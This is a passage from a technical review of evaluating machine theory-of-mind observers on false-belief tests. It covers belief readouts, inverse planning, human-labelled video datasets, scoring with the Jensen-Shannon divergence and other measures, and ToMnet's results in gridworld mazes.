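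How much a readout can recover also depends on what the network keeps in memory. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) found that as recurrent networks learn a task, their memory holds more information about what matters for choosing actions and less about what doesn't. If an evaluator trained a belief head on the finished network of an actor whose goal is the blue object, the head might recover little about the pink one. Rabinowitz's team included the belief loss in the actor's own training, which probably reduced the problem because it trained the network to keep track of every object. But their actors may therefore have tracked objects better than actors trained for reward alone.

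*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical support for readouts. It proves that even a simple linear memory can reproduce the belief exactly, up to a fixed final transformation, when the world changes in a fully predictable way. Random swaps break that condition. The proof also doesn't show that a particular trained network holds the belief, only that such a memory can.

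A different design makes the actor use the belief it reports. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), the network computes a belief from its input and passes it to the rest of the policy, which chooses the action. The policy also needs information that the belief doesn't contain, such as where the walls are, and receives it through a second channel. Without a restriction, that channel could also carry the belief that the policy acts on, leaving the reported belief unused. Training therefore penalizes any statistical dependence between the reported belief and the second channel. This gives the reported belief a part in choosing actions, although the penalty reduces leakage without ruling it out.

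Where possible, an evaluator should obtain both the readout and the exact posterior. If the two agree but b̂ differs from them, the observer is wrong about the actor. If they disagree and b̂ matches the posterior, the observer may be predicting the belief of an ideal actor instead of the actor it observes.

### Inferring the belief from behaviour

Without access to the actor's network or a record of its observations, an evaluator can work backwards from what the actor does. This is called inverse planning. The evaluator assumes that the actor chooses sensible actions given its beliefs and desires, then asks which combinations would make the observed actions likely:

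P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) used this approach to infer beliefs and desires together, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended it to what the actor can see. In their best-known example, a hungry student can see a Korean food truck, but a wall hides the other parking spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the wall, finds a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. As *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) explains, the sensible conclusion is that the student's favourite is Mexican food, which neither truck sells. It also follows that the student thought a Mexican truck might be behind the wall. The model's inferences closely matched those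 of human participants.

One short path reveals both a belief and a desire here because the student goes out of the way to look and then turns back. Often, though, different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same action. Suppose box A holds a blue object and box B a pink one, and the objects swap places. The actor, which may or may not have been watching, then walks to A. Either it wants the blue object and missed the swap, or it wants the pink object and saw the swap. If the evaluator starts with even odds on what the actor wants and on whether it was watching, both explanations are equally likely, so the walk provides no evidence about whether the actor's belief is false. If earlier episodes have shown that the actor wants blue with probability 0.9, the probability that it missed the swap also rises to 0.9.

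Economists who infer people's preferences from their choices have the same problem on a larger scale. Many combinations of beliefs and rewards produce identical behaviour. Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns in a standard model of decision-making with the number of facts that behaviour can supply. By their formula, a world with nine states and three actions has 262 unknowns, and behaviour supplies only 18 facts. Most of the unknowns are beliefs about what each action will lead to, rather than about where a hidden object is.

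An observer can infer an actor's beliefs when the actor's reward is known. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win. Using this assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers could infer how the players believed the direction of their serve affected their chances. An evaluator who sets the actor's rewards also knows them, and should use that knowledge to infer the actor's beliefs.

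Assuming that actors behave sensibly can also lead to errors. A common version of this assumption, used in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), allows for mistakes but makes an action less likely the worse it is for the actor's goals. An evaluator using this version would wrongly treat the sluggish 5×5 actor's failure to step toward the blue object as evidence that the actor had not seen it arrive. An observer that relied on the same assumption would make the same error, and the evaluator would score that error as a correct prediction.

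Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, met another ambiguity when they modelled people deciding whether to evacuate from a disaster. Their model learns beliefs such as "my home is in danger" from people's actions, without labels for the beliefs. The actions alone can't determine which value of a belief means "yes" and which means "no", since a model with the two reversed could fit the actions equally well. Chen and colleagues used a language model's representation of the words to help settle which was which. They then compared the inferred beliefs with people's separate reports of their own thinking, a check that most uses of inverse planning lack.

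Ying and colleagues hold that probabilistic judgments about other minds have no ground-truth answer, so they score their system by how closely its ratings match those of human participants. That is reasonable for a model of human judgment, but if people tend to misread a certain kind of actor, an observer that shares their mistake will score well even if it gets the actor's belief wrong. In a false-belief test with artificial actors, the evaluator can usually make a better comparison, against a record of what each actor believes. Doering and colleagues, for example, store each pedestrian's beliefs as a list. They argue that without such a record, nobody can distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has learned something that only correlates with them in behaviour.

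### Asking people to label the belief

For videos of real people, researchers have no network or simulator from which to read the beliefs, so they rely on human labels. In *Explicit Modelling of Theory of Mind for Belief Prediction in Nonverbal Social Interactions*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) tested a neural network called MToMnet on two collections of labelled videos.

The first, BOSS, contains 900 videos of pairs of people who have to cooperate without speaking. One person has a task, such as circling words on a magazine cover, and has to get the other to pick the right tool from a table. The label for each person in each frame is one of 27 objects. The second, TBD, contains 88 videos of everyday interactions. Its labels describe whether a person's belief about an object occurs, disappears, updates or stays the same ("null") during a five-frame clip.

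Labels like these can't express degrees of belief. In the two-box example, a person choosing one label for the actor's belief would choose box A, which amounts to (1, 0), so an observer that correctly predicted (0.9, 0.1) would seem slightly underconfident. The labels are also indirect. An onlooker has to infer the belief from the same behaviour the observer sees, and a participant who labels the video afterwards has to remember what they thought at the time, even though they may have learned the truth since.

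False beliefs are rare in natural footage, and in TBD nearly all of them are labelled "null", because a person who misses a change doesn't change their mind. By Bortoletto and colleagues' counts, "null" is the right label for 100 of the 103 test cases of a false belief about an object, and for all 24 cases of a false belief about what the other person believes. A program that always answered "null" would therefore score 97% and 100%, while the best versions of MToMnet reached 78% and 93%. The false-belief cases alone therefore can't show that an observer understands anything about belief, although such a program would do badly on the whole collection, where only 38% of the test labels for beliefs about objects are "null".

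Errors in the other annotations matter too. BOSS came with boxes marking where the objects were in each frame, but Bortoletto and colleagues found them so inaccurate that they made new ones with an object-detection program. MToMnet's accuracy improved substantially with the new boxes. Its earlier mistakes were partly due to bad information about the scene, but an evaluator could easily have attributed them to a failure to understand belief.

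### Two limits on predicting beliefs directly

Rabinowitz and colleagues doubted that their method of predicting beliefs would scale. The first of their two reasons is that the observer needs other agents' beliefs as training data. In the maze it got them from the actors' belief heads, as if every actor constantly announced where it thought everything was. People get far less information about each other's beliefs. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that people might instead learn from their own beliefs, since they have some access to them, even if that access is biased and noisy.

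The second reason is that nobody can predict another agent's beliefs about everything. Five objects with 122 outcomes each require 610 probabilities, which is manageable, but a separate set for each object leaves out how the beliefs are connected. For example, after passing the subgoal, an actor should think that probably nothing has moved, but that if one object has moved, at least one other must have moved too. A full description would need a probability for each of the about 27 billion combinations of outcomes.

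People avoid this problem by working out what someone believes about a particular matter when they need to know. Rabinowitz and colleagues propose that an observer could likewise form a compact summary of another agent's beliefs and query it about any particular matter. Until an observer can do this, the evaluator has to decide in advance which beliefs to test, and a good score gives no information about the others.

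### First-order and second-order beliefs

Papers in this field count levels of belief in two ways. Oguntola and colleagues start from the predicting agent. Its belief about the world is first-order, and its prediction of another agent's belief is second-order. Psychologists usually start from the belief the child has to work out. "Where does Sally think the marble is?" is a first-order question, although the child who answers it has a belief about Sally's belief. A second-order question is "Where does Anne think that Sally thinks the marble is?"

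| | Oguntola and colleagues | Psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| The observer believes that the object is in B | First-order belief | No attribution of belief |
| The observer believes that the actor thinks it is in A | Second-order belief | First-order attribution |
| The observer believes that the actor thinks a third agent thinks it is in A | One order higher | Second-order attribution |

The predicted belief b̂ is therefore a second-order belief in Oguntola and colleagues' terms, but the test that uses it is a first-order false-belief test. A report that an agent "has second-order beliefs" may mean only that it can do what the Sally-Anne test requires. The paper's example of a locked door also seems to have its labels reversed. If the door is locked and agent A thinks it is unlocked, agent B should believe that it is locked and that A thinks it is unlocked, but the paper states the opposite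 on both points.

Bortoletto and colleagues describe a TBD video that shows a second-order false belief. A woman thinks her partner has left the room, and she moves an apple from a backpack to behind her laptop. She believes he still thinks it is in the backpack, but he is standing by the door and has seen her move it. Both are right about where the apple is, and she is wrong only about what he believes. To represent her mistake, an evaluator needs a probability distribution over what she thinks he believes, in addition to one for each person's belief about the apple.

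## Scoring predictions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence

The actor's belief and the observer's prediction of it are lists of probabilities over the same outcomes, as are two policies or two successor representations. To score a prediction, the evaluator needs a number for how much the two lists differ. Rabinowitz and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), and several later studies followed them. The JSD averages two values of an older measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

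### The Kullback-Leibler divergence

Suppose that outcomes follow the probabilities p and an observer forecasts q. The KL divergence is the observer's average extra surprisal, compared with an observer that forecast p:

KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

Base-2 logarithms give a result in bits and natural logarithms give one in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

The KL divergence is the cross-entropy loss minus the entropy of the actor's belief, which measures the actor's own uncertainty, so a perfect prediction scores zero. In the two-box example, where the actor's belief is (0.9, 0.1), a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) has a KL divergence of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

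KL divergence has two drawbacks. The first is that its value depends on the order of the distributions. From (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.53 bits, but from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) it is 0.74 bits. This is acceptable when an evaluator compares a prediction with a target, because the target naturally goes first, but a comparison between a swap run and a no-swap run has no natural order.

The second drawback is worse. *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) notes that KL is infinite if the observer gives zero probability to something the actor thinks possible. The egocentric prediction (0, 1) therefore scores infinity, but so does (1, 0), which picks the right box and is only slightly overconfident. One such case in a thousand episodes also makes the average infinite. Adding the KL divergences in both directions gives the Jeffreys divergence, one of several symmetric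 versions that *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) lists. It doesn't depend on the order of the two distributions, but it can still be infinite.

### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

The JSD compares each distribution with the average of the two:

m = (p + q) / 2

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

For the belief (0.9, 0.1) and the prediction (0.5, 0.5), the average m is (0.7, 0.3). The KL divergence from the belief to m is 0.168 bits and from the prediction to m is 0.126 bits, so the JSD, which is the mean of the two, is 0.147 bits. Swapping the belief and the prediction doesn't change m or the JSD.

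The JSD is never infinite. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) proves this from the fact that m(x) is at least half of p(x), so the ratio p(x)/m(x) is at most 2 and its base-2 logarithm is at most 1. Each KL term is therefore at most 1 bit, and so is their average, the JSD. In nats the limit is ln 2, about 0.69. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) shows that two distributions reach this limit only if they have no outcome in common.

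*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explains the JSD, measured in bits, as a guessing game. A coin toss selects either p or q, and you see one outcome drawn from the selected distribution. The JSD is how much that outcome reduces your uncertainty about which distribution it came from. It ranges from 0 bits, when the outcome gives you no information about its source, to 1 bit, when a single outcome is enough to identify it.

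The JSD can break the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so it is not a distance in the mathematical sense. The JSD between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1 bit, but the two steps through (0.5, 0.5) are 0.31 bits each, or 0.62 bits in total. The square root of the JSD obeys the rule, so it is a metric. An evaluator may need that property to group actors by how similar their policies are, but it hardly matters for scoring predictions.

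### Scoring the two-box predictions

The scores below compare six predictions with the actor's belief of (0.9, 0.1) after the object has moved to box B without the actor seeing it.

| Predicted belief | JSD (bits) | KL from belief to prediction (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| (1, 0) | 0.052 | infinite |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| (0.05, 0.95) | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| (0, 1) | 0.76 | infinite |
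| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0 |

The JSD gives different scores to an overconfident prediction and an egocentric one, and the score for an observer that has no idea falls between them. This order is sensible, but the sizes of the scores can be unintuitive. A prediction of (0.8, 0.2), which is noticeably off, scores only 0.014 because for small differences the JSD shrinks roughly with the square of the difference.

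The upper end of the scale can also mislead. No prediction in this example scores worse than 0.76, because the actor gives box B a probability of 0.1. A less certain actor would lower the worst possible score further. An average of 0.15 may therefore seem close to perfect, even though an observer that always answers (0.5, 0.5) gets the same score. Researchers should report the observer's score alongside those of a few reference predictions, such as the egocentric one and an even spread over all outcomes.

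Another kind of experiment shows how much such references help. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) observed two simulated agents, a medic and an explorer, searching for victims. They inferred each agent's rewards from its behaviour, then compared the action probabilities those rewards produce with the real ones. The mean JSD for the medic was between 0.10 and 0.13, which is less impressive than it looks because an agent with exactly the opposite goals scored 0.25. The explorer's result is much more convincing, with 0.02 to 0.04 for the inferred rewards against 0.32 for opposite goals.

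### Why Rabinowitz and colleagues chose it

Rabinowitz and colleagues explain in an appendix that they chose the Jensen-Shannon divergence because they wanted one standard measure for changes in policies, successor representations and beliefs. They also tried the KL divergence and generally got similar results, but the estimates varied more because KL is very sensitive to outcomes that have very little probability under one of the distributions. This affected beliefs and successor representations most because they are often sparse. For example, an actor that is sure where the blue object is assigns almost no probability to the other 121 outcomes.

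The usual remedy is to add a little probability to every outcome before computing KL. The team preferred to avoid this because someone has to choose the amount, and the KL score depends heavily on that choice. In the two-box example, if the egocentric observer gives box A a probability of one in a thousand instead of zero, its KL score is 8.5 bits. At one in a million, it is 17.5 bits. The observer makes the same mistake in both cases, and its JSD barely changes, from 0.75 bits to 0.76.

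KL divergence works when no predicted probability is near zero. Rabinowitz and colleagues used it in an earlier experiment to compare the predicted and true policies of agents that moved at random.

Evaluators who use the JSD sometimes still have to fill in missing probabilities. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) applies it to a language model's successive beliefs about the answer to a problem, and uses it instead of KL for much the same reasons. The software that runs such models typically reports probabilities for only the 20 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). When a token is on one list and missing from the other, the method gives it half the smallest probability on the list that lacks it. That number is arbitrary too, though the JSD limits its effect on the result.

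### Sensitivity scores and error scores

Evaluators use the JSD in two different ways, and papers don't always make it obvious which one a graph shows.

The sensitivity score compares the two runs of a matched pair. The evaluator computes the JSD between the actor's policy after a swap and its policy without one, then does the same with the observer's two predictions:

actor's sensitivity = JSD(p without swap, p with swap)

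observer's sensitivity = JSD(p̂ without swap, p̂ with swap)

If the observer understands what the actor can see, the two numbers should be similar. Both should be high when the actor sees the swap, and near zero for the actor's next step when it doesn't. Rabinowitz and colleagues plot these numbers against swap distance for policies, successor representations and beliefs.

The error score compares the prediction directly with its target:

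error = JSD(p, p̂)

Wu and colleagues' policy comparison is an error score, as is the main result of the light-room study, in which Nguyen and colleagues compared predicted with true successor representations at the moment the actor returned to the key room. Lower error scores are better, while sensitivity scores are judged by how closely they match a target value.

The sensitivity score can match exactly even when the prediction is wrong. Suppose there are three locations, and the actor watches the object move from the first to the second. The observer detects that the actor saw something, but predicts the third location instead of the second.

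| | Without swap | With swap | Sensitivity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's belief | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.447 |
| Observer's prediction | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.447 |
| Error (bits) | 0 | 0.447 | |

On a plot of sensitivity scores this observer is perfect. The error score shows the mistake at once.

The problem is most serious in the false-belief case. After an unseen swap, the actor's next-step policy doesn't change, so its sensitivity is zero. Any program whose output never changes also has zero sensitivity, even if its predictions are wrong. A low score on unseen swaps is therefore informative only if the same observer scores high on swaps the actor saw.

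The sensitivity score is still useful because an observer's constant errors cancel out. For example, an observer that is always too cautious might predict (0.7, 0.3) in both runs when the actor's belief is (0.9, 0.1). Its error score is 0.05 bits each time, but its sensitivity of zero correctly shows that it expected the unseen swap to make no difference. An evaluator who wants to know whether the observer separates its own knowledge from the actor's may care about this more than about calibration. Reporting both scores is the best practice.

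Different kinds of mistake can have the same error score. Suppose the object moves from the first location to the second without the actor seeing it, and the actor still believes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). An observer that predicts (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) is making a nearly egocentric prediction, while one that predicts (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) is wrong in some other way. Both predictions have an error of 0.447 bits. The evaluator can tell them apart by also recording the probability each prediction gives the object's real location, which is 0.8 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

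### The same mistake in three predictions

The size of an error also depends on which of the actor's distributions the evaluator scores. In the nine-cell corridor, the actor heads left after the unseen jump and turns round in cell 3. Suppose two observers both predict this wrongly. One ignores the jump and predicts that the actor will find the square in cell 1. The other is egocentric and predicts that the actor will walk straight to cell 9.

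| Error score (bits) | Next step | Successor representation, discount 0.5 | Successor representation, discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer that ignores the jump | 0 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Egocentric observer | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the egocentric observer has the better score. It wrongly expects the actor to know where the square is, but the actor eventually walks to cell 9 anyway, so much of the predicted path is correct. With a discount factor of 0.5, the egocentric observer has the worse score, because most of the weight falls on the first few steps, when the actor is still acting on its false belief. An evaluator who looked only at long-term predictions could conclude that egocentric reasoning works fairly well.

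This is a good reason to report several discount factors, as Rabinowitz and colleagues and the light-room study both do, and to score the next step separately. Scoring only the next step isn't enough, since the observer that ignores the jump predicts that step exactly.

Wu and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they compared two versions of their method. They measured the JSD between policies and how closely the agents' totals for actions such as searches and evacuations matched the originals. For both the medic and the explorer, the version with the slightly better JSD had totals that matched less closely. They didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant, so it may be noise. Still, similar action probabilities at each step don't necessarily produce similar behaviour over a whole episode.

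Averaging can hide errors too. If an unseen move concerns only one of five objects, an egocentric observer may have an error of 0.76 bits for that object and zero for the other four. The average is 0.15 bits, which looks like mild uncertainty, so the evaluator should score the moved object separately. The evaluator should also compute the JSD for each matched pair before averaging. If a swap sends the actor left in one maze and right in another, averaging the policies first can cancel the two shifts and leave a JSD of zero.

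### When distance matters

The JSD treats outcomes as labels with no positions. If the actor is certain that the square is in cell 1, a prediction of cell 2 and a prediction of cell 9 both score 1 bit.

When beliefs are graded, the JSD can favor an egocentric prediction over one that nearly matches the actor's false belief. For example, an actor might assign a probability of 0.9 to cell 1 and 0.1 to cell 9, where the square really is. One observer predicts 0.9 for cell 2 and 0.1 for cell 9. This prediction reflects the actor's mistake and is off by only one cell, but its error is 0.90 bits. The egocentric observer, which assigns all the probability to cell 9, has a lower error of 0.76 bits.

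The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, corrects this. It treats probability as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. For the near miss, 0.9 of the probability must move one cell, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.9. For the egocentric prediction, the same amount must move eight cells, so the Wasserstein distance is 7.2.

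The Wasserstein distance requires a sensible distance between every two outcomes, and often there isn't one. Two cells on either side of a wall are neighbours on the map but may be a long walk apart. The outcome "absent" has no distance from any cell, and there is no sensible distance between two boxes on a table, or between stepping left and staying put. The Wasserstein distance is a good second measure for beliefs and successor representations on an open grid, but it is usually the wrong one for policies.

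A simpler alternative is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Chen and colleagues use it to measure how much a person's beliefs change from one moment to the next, and then check whether the changes are larger when the person also changes what they are doing. L1 treats a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 the same as a rise from 0 to 0.1, whereas the JSD with two outcomes is 0.007 bits for the first and 0.052 for the second. Which measure is better depends on the question, though going from "impossible" to "possible" is arguably a bigger change of mind than becoming slightly surer. Like the JSD, L1 ignores distance on the grid.

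### Noise that looks like a difference

An evaluator can usually read a policy or a belief head's output directly from a network, but a successor representation often has to be estimated from repeated runs. Two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly, and because the JSD can't be negative, these chance differences raise the score instead of canceling out.

*Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model* (2026) works out how far, for banks that want to know whether their customers have changed. With k possible outcomes and large samples of sizes M and N from identical distributions, the measured JSD in nats behaves like

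⅛ (1/M + 1/N) × χ²

where χ² is a random quantity that follows the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, whose average is k − 1. If both samples have size N, the average is (k − 1)/(4N) nats.

Suppose an evaluator runs an actor 200 times with a swap and 200 times without, and records which of nine cells the actor is in after ten steps. If the swap makes no difference, the expected JSD is still 8/800 = 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits. With 20 runs of each kind, the expected JSD is about 0.14 bits, nearly the score of the observer that doesn't know which box the actor favours. The formula is only rough for samples that small, but too few runs can still make a swap with no effect appear to have one.

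The bias is most misleading when the true divergence is zero. For example, if the actor did not see a swap, the bias can produce a positive sensitivity score, which may look like evidence that the actor noticed. If the evaluator compares a sampled distribution with an observer's exact probabilities, only one distribution has sampling noise, and the bias is halved.

The simplest check is to run the no-swap branch twice, with the same number of runs each time, and compute the JSD between the two sets. The sets differ only by chance, so a swap's JSD has to exceed this score before it counts as an effect. In the example with 200 runs, chance alone would produce a JSD above about 0.028 bits one time in twenty.

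*Bootstrap Methods* offers a correction for when the evaluator cannot collect new runs. The evaluator resamples the existing runs, measures how much resampling raises the score, and subtracts that amount. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) finds that when there are very many possible outcomes and most are rare, as with words, the bias falls more slowly than 1/N, so collecting more data helps less than the formula suggests. This might apply to an agent that describes its beliefs in free text, but not to a maze with 122 outcomes.

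### Square roots and correlations

Some errors come from software. The `jensenshannon` function in the Python library SciPy returns the square root of the JSD, computed with natural logarithms by default. For the egocentric prediction in the two-box example, it returns 0.72, which is close enough to the correct 0.76 bits that the error is easy to miss. For the prediction (0.8, 0.2), it returns 0.10 instead of 0.014. SciPy's documentation is clear about the square root, but other packages follow different conventions. A GitHub user reported one package that labels its result a distance but returns the divergence.

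Averaging the square root of the JSD instead of the JSD itself can change which observer scores better. Suppose one observer predicts perfectly in half of the episodes and has an error of 0.5 bits in the rest, while another has an error of 0.2 bits in every episode. The second has the lower mean JSD (0.20 against 0.25), but the first has the lower mean square root (0.35 against 0.45). Researchers should therefore report whether they took the root, as well as which logarithm base they used.

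SciPy's function also rescales any list that doesn't add up to 1, so an evaluator who forgets to include "absent" among the outcomes will get a plausible score and no warning.

In their key-door study, Nguyen and colleagues compared two observers by how well their sensitivity scores correlated with the actor's. A correlation shows whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, but not whether they are similar in size. Suppose the actor's sensitivity at swap distances of one to four cells is 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 bits. An observer with scores of 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 and 0 has a perfect correlation of 1, although it predicts hardly any reaction. An observer with scores of 0.36, 0.34, 0.32 and 0.30 also has a correlation of 1, but it predicts a substantial reaction to a swap that the actor can't see, which is the mistake the test is meant to detect. Plotting the observer's and the actor's scores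 on the same axes, or reporting the average gap between them, would reveal both errors.

### When the evaluator sees only what the actor did

So far the target has been a full set of probabilities, but often the evaluator knows only that the actor stepped left. Scoring a forecast by its JSD from that outcome, written as (1, 0), rewards predictors for reporting probabilities more extreme than their actual estimates.

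Suppose the actor goes to box A with a true probability of 0.7. An observer that forecasts 0.7 is exactly right. But averaged over many trials, the forecast with the lowest JSD is about 0.82:

| Forecast for box A | Mean JSD (bits) | Mean log score (bits) | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.266 | 0.881 | 0.42 |
| 0.82 | 0.258 | 0.943 | 0.45 |

Lower scores are better in every column. When the true probability is 0.9, a forecast of about 0.998 gets the best JSD on average. An observer that had learned the graded belief (0.9, 0.1) would therefore score worse than one that treated the actor as practically certain.

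A scoring rule is proper if no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. The JSD between a forecast and a single outcome is not proper, but the log score and the Brier score are. The log score is the surprisal of what happened under the forecast. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, counting what happened as 1 and everything else as 0.

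The log score depends only on the probability the observer gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes severely. If the observer gave zero probability to the step the actor took, the score is infinite, as with KL. This is appropriate in training, where networks rarely output an exact zero. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained their observer with losses of this kind. The Brier score never exceeds 2, so it is safer for averaging over forecasts that may contain zeros, such as percentages that an agent states in words.

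The light-room study may have this problem. It defines the successor representation from the path of a single episode. If the ground truth for its error scores also came from single episodes, overconfident observers would score better than they should, because the actors search at random once they find that the key has moved. Averaging many runs, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did for their actor, brings the target close to the true probabilities, leaving only the small sampling bias.

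### When plain accuracy is enough

Accuracy is widely understood and works fine when each case has one correct label and the possible labels are about equally common. It can be badly misleading when false beliefs are rare, as they usually are.

The model that Doering and colleagues trained on their simulated pedestrians was 76.1% accurate at predicting which of the 24 places each pedestrian thinks are open. A program that always answered "open" would never attribute a false belief to anybody, but it would be more accurate, at 79% or higher, because no pedestrian has more than five false beliefs.

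The researchers therefore put more weight on the F1 score for the false beliefs, which combines precision (the share of the model's "closed" answers that are right) with recall (the share of the "closed" beliefs that it finds). Their model got 33.3%, while the program that always answers "open" gets 0%. They take this as evidence that the model can really detect false beliefs. The evidence is fairly weak, because a program that always answers "closed" would get between about 20% and 31%, depending on how many places the pedestrians think are closed. This range assumes that the eight belief configurations are equally common and that one of them contains no false beliefs.

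The choice of measure depends mostly on what the evaluator has to compare:

| What the evaluator has | Suitable measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The actor's full belief or policy | Error score (JSD) | Report the egocentric prediction's score too |
| Both runs of a matched pair | Sensitivity score (JSD), plus the error score | A matching shift can be a shift to the wrong place |
| Beliefs or paths on a map where near misses count | Wasserstein distance, plus the JSD | Needs a meaningful distance between outcomes |
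| Frequencies from repeated runs | JSD, with a no-swap comparison | Small samples raise the score |
| Only what the actor did | Log score, or Brier score if forecasts may contain zeros | Don't use the JSD |
| One label per case, with labels about equally common | Accuracy | Doesn't measure confidence |
| One label per case, with false beliefs rare | Precision, recall and F1 for the false beliefs | Compare with programs that always give the same answer |

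## Running the test on trained observers in gridworlds

Besides a maze, actors with known beliefs and a way to score predictions, the test needs an observer. Rabinowitz and colleagues built one called ToMnet, short for "Theory of Mind neural network". It learns to predict actors' behavior by watching many of them in many mazes, without being given any rules about seeing or believing.

### How ToMnet works

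Rabinowitz and colleagues built ToMnet from three networks trained together. The character net takes four complete past episodes of an actor, converts each into eight numbers, and sums these across episodes. The result, called the character embedding, can represent traits of the actor that stay the same from maze to maze, such as a preference for blue or a small field of view.

In an earlier experiment, with actors that could see the whole maze, the character net often needed only one past episode. If the actor had made a long trip to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange in a new maze, wherever it started. If the actor had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would generally take a nearby one again.

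The mental-state net reads the current episode up to the step before the prediction and outputs 32 numbers for each cell of the maze. These numbers can record where the objects used to be and where the actor has been.

The prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state of the maze. It outputs a probability for each of the actor's five actions (four moves and staying put), the probability that the actor will collect each object, and successor representations for discount factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The team added the belief head for later experiments.

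In the corridor, the actor stands in cell 5 and the blue square has jumped from cell 1 to cell 9. The present state shows the square in cell 9, and only the mental-state net carries information about its old position. ToMnet has to rely on that old position to predict a step left. For an actor with a 9×9 window, which saw the jump, ToMnet has to rely on the new position. Most of its evidence about the window comes from the character net.

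To train ToMnet, the researchers cut each current episode at a random step, gave the network everything before the cut and had it predict what followed. The next-action loss is the surprisal of the action the actor took. The object loss is the surprisal of whether the actor collected each object, and the successor-representation loss is the cross-entropy between the predicted representation and the discounted path the actor followed. The losses have equal weight. None of them refers to swaps, and without the belief head ToMnet learns from behaviour alone.

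ToMnet trained on two million batches of 16 samples, or 32 million samples in all. Mao and colleagues cite a criticism by the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger, who compared ToMnet's ability to infer goals with that of a six-month-old infant. An infant who learned the same way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. ToMnet's results are therefore weak evidence about how children learn from behaviour, though they show what a network can learn from it.

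Rabinowitz and colleagues also checked whether ToMnet needs both the character net and the mental-state net. They used a mixed group of actors, some of them blind or without memory, and measured the loss on actors that ToMnet had not met in training. Lower is better:

| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Objects collected | Successor representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither net | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
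| Mental-state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Both nets | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

If these losses are in nats, the typical probability that ToMnet gave to the actor's real next action rose from about 33% with neither net to 48% with both. When the researchers gave the full ToMnet another actor's character embedding, the loss for the next action rose to 1.69, which is worse than the 1.61 it would score by giving all five actions the same probability. ToMnet's predictions therefore clearly depend on having the right actor's embedding. However, these losses are averages over ordinary moments, few of which involve a false belief.

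### ToMnet on the forced and natural tests

The forced test measures how much a swap lowers the probability that an actor turns back toward the blue object's old cell. The actor has a 5×5 window, so it sees swaps only up to two cells away. ToMnet's input includes every swap, along with past episodes that reveal the actor's preference for blue.

ToMnet correctly predicted that the actor would become much less likely to turn back when the blue object moved within the actor's view, and would carry on as before when the object moved farther away. An egocentric observer would have predicted a large drop in the likelihood of turning back at every distance, and an observer that ignored swaps would have predicted none.

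Rabinowitz and colleagues report this result as a graph and judge it by its shape. They set no passing threshold and give no error score, so the graph shows that ToMnet's predictions change in the right direction but not how accurate they are.

On the natural test, which the researchers scored by sensitivity, ToMnet overestimated how much the actor would react to distant swaps. Its predictions were more sensitive to nearby swaps, like the actor's next-step policy, but their sensitivity did not drop sharply at the edge of the window.

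One would expect a soft boundary from an observer that is unsure what the actor saw. Suppose the actor steps left with probability 0.9 if it missed the swap and 0.05 if it saw the swap. An observer that is 80% sure the actor missed it should predict a step left with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. If the remaining probability goes mostly to a step right, the observer's sensitivity score is about 0.05 bits, although the actor's is zero.

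That explanation is weaker here than it looks, because every actor in this first natural test had a 5×5 window. ToMnet learned a gradual boundary, although it could have learned a fixed one of two cells and been right about all of them.

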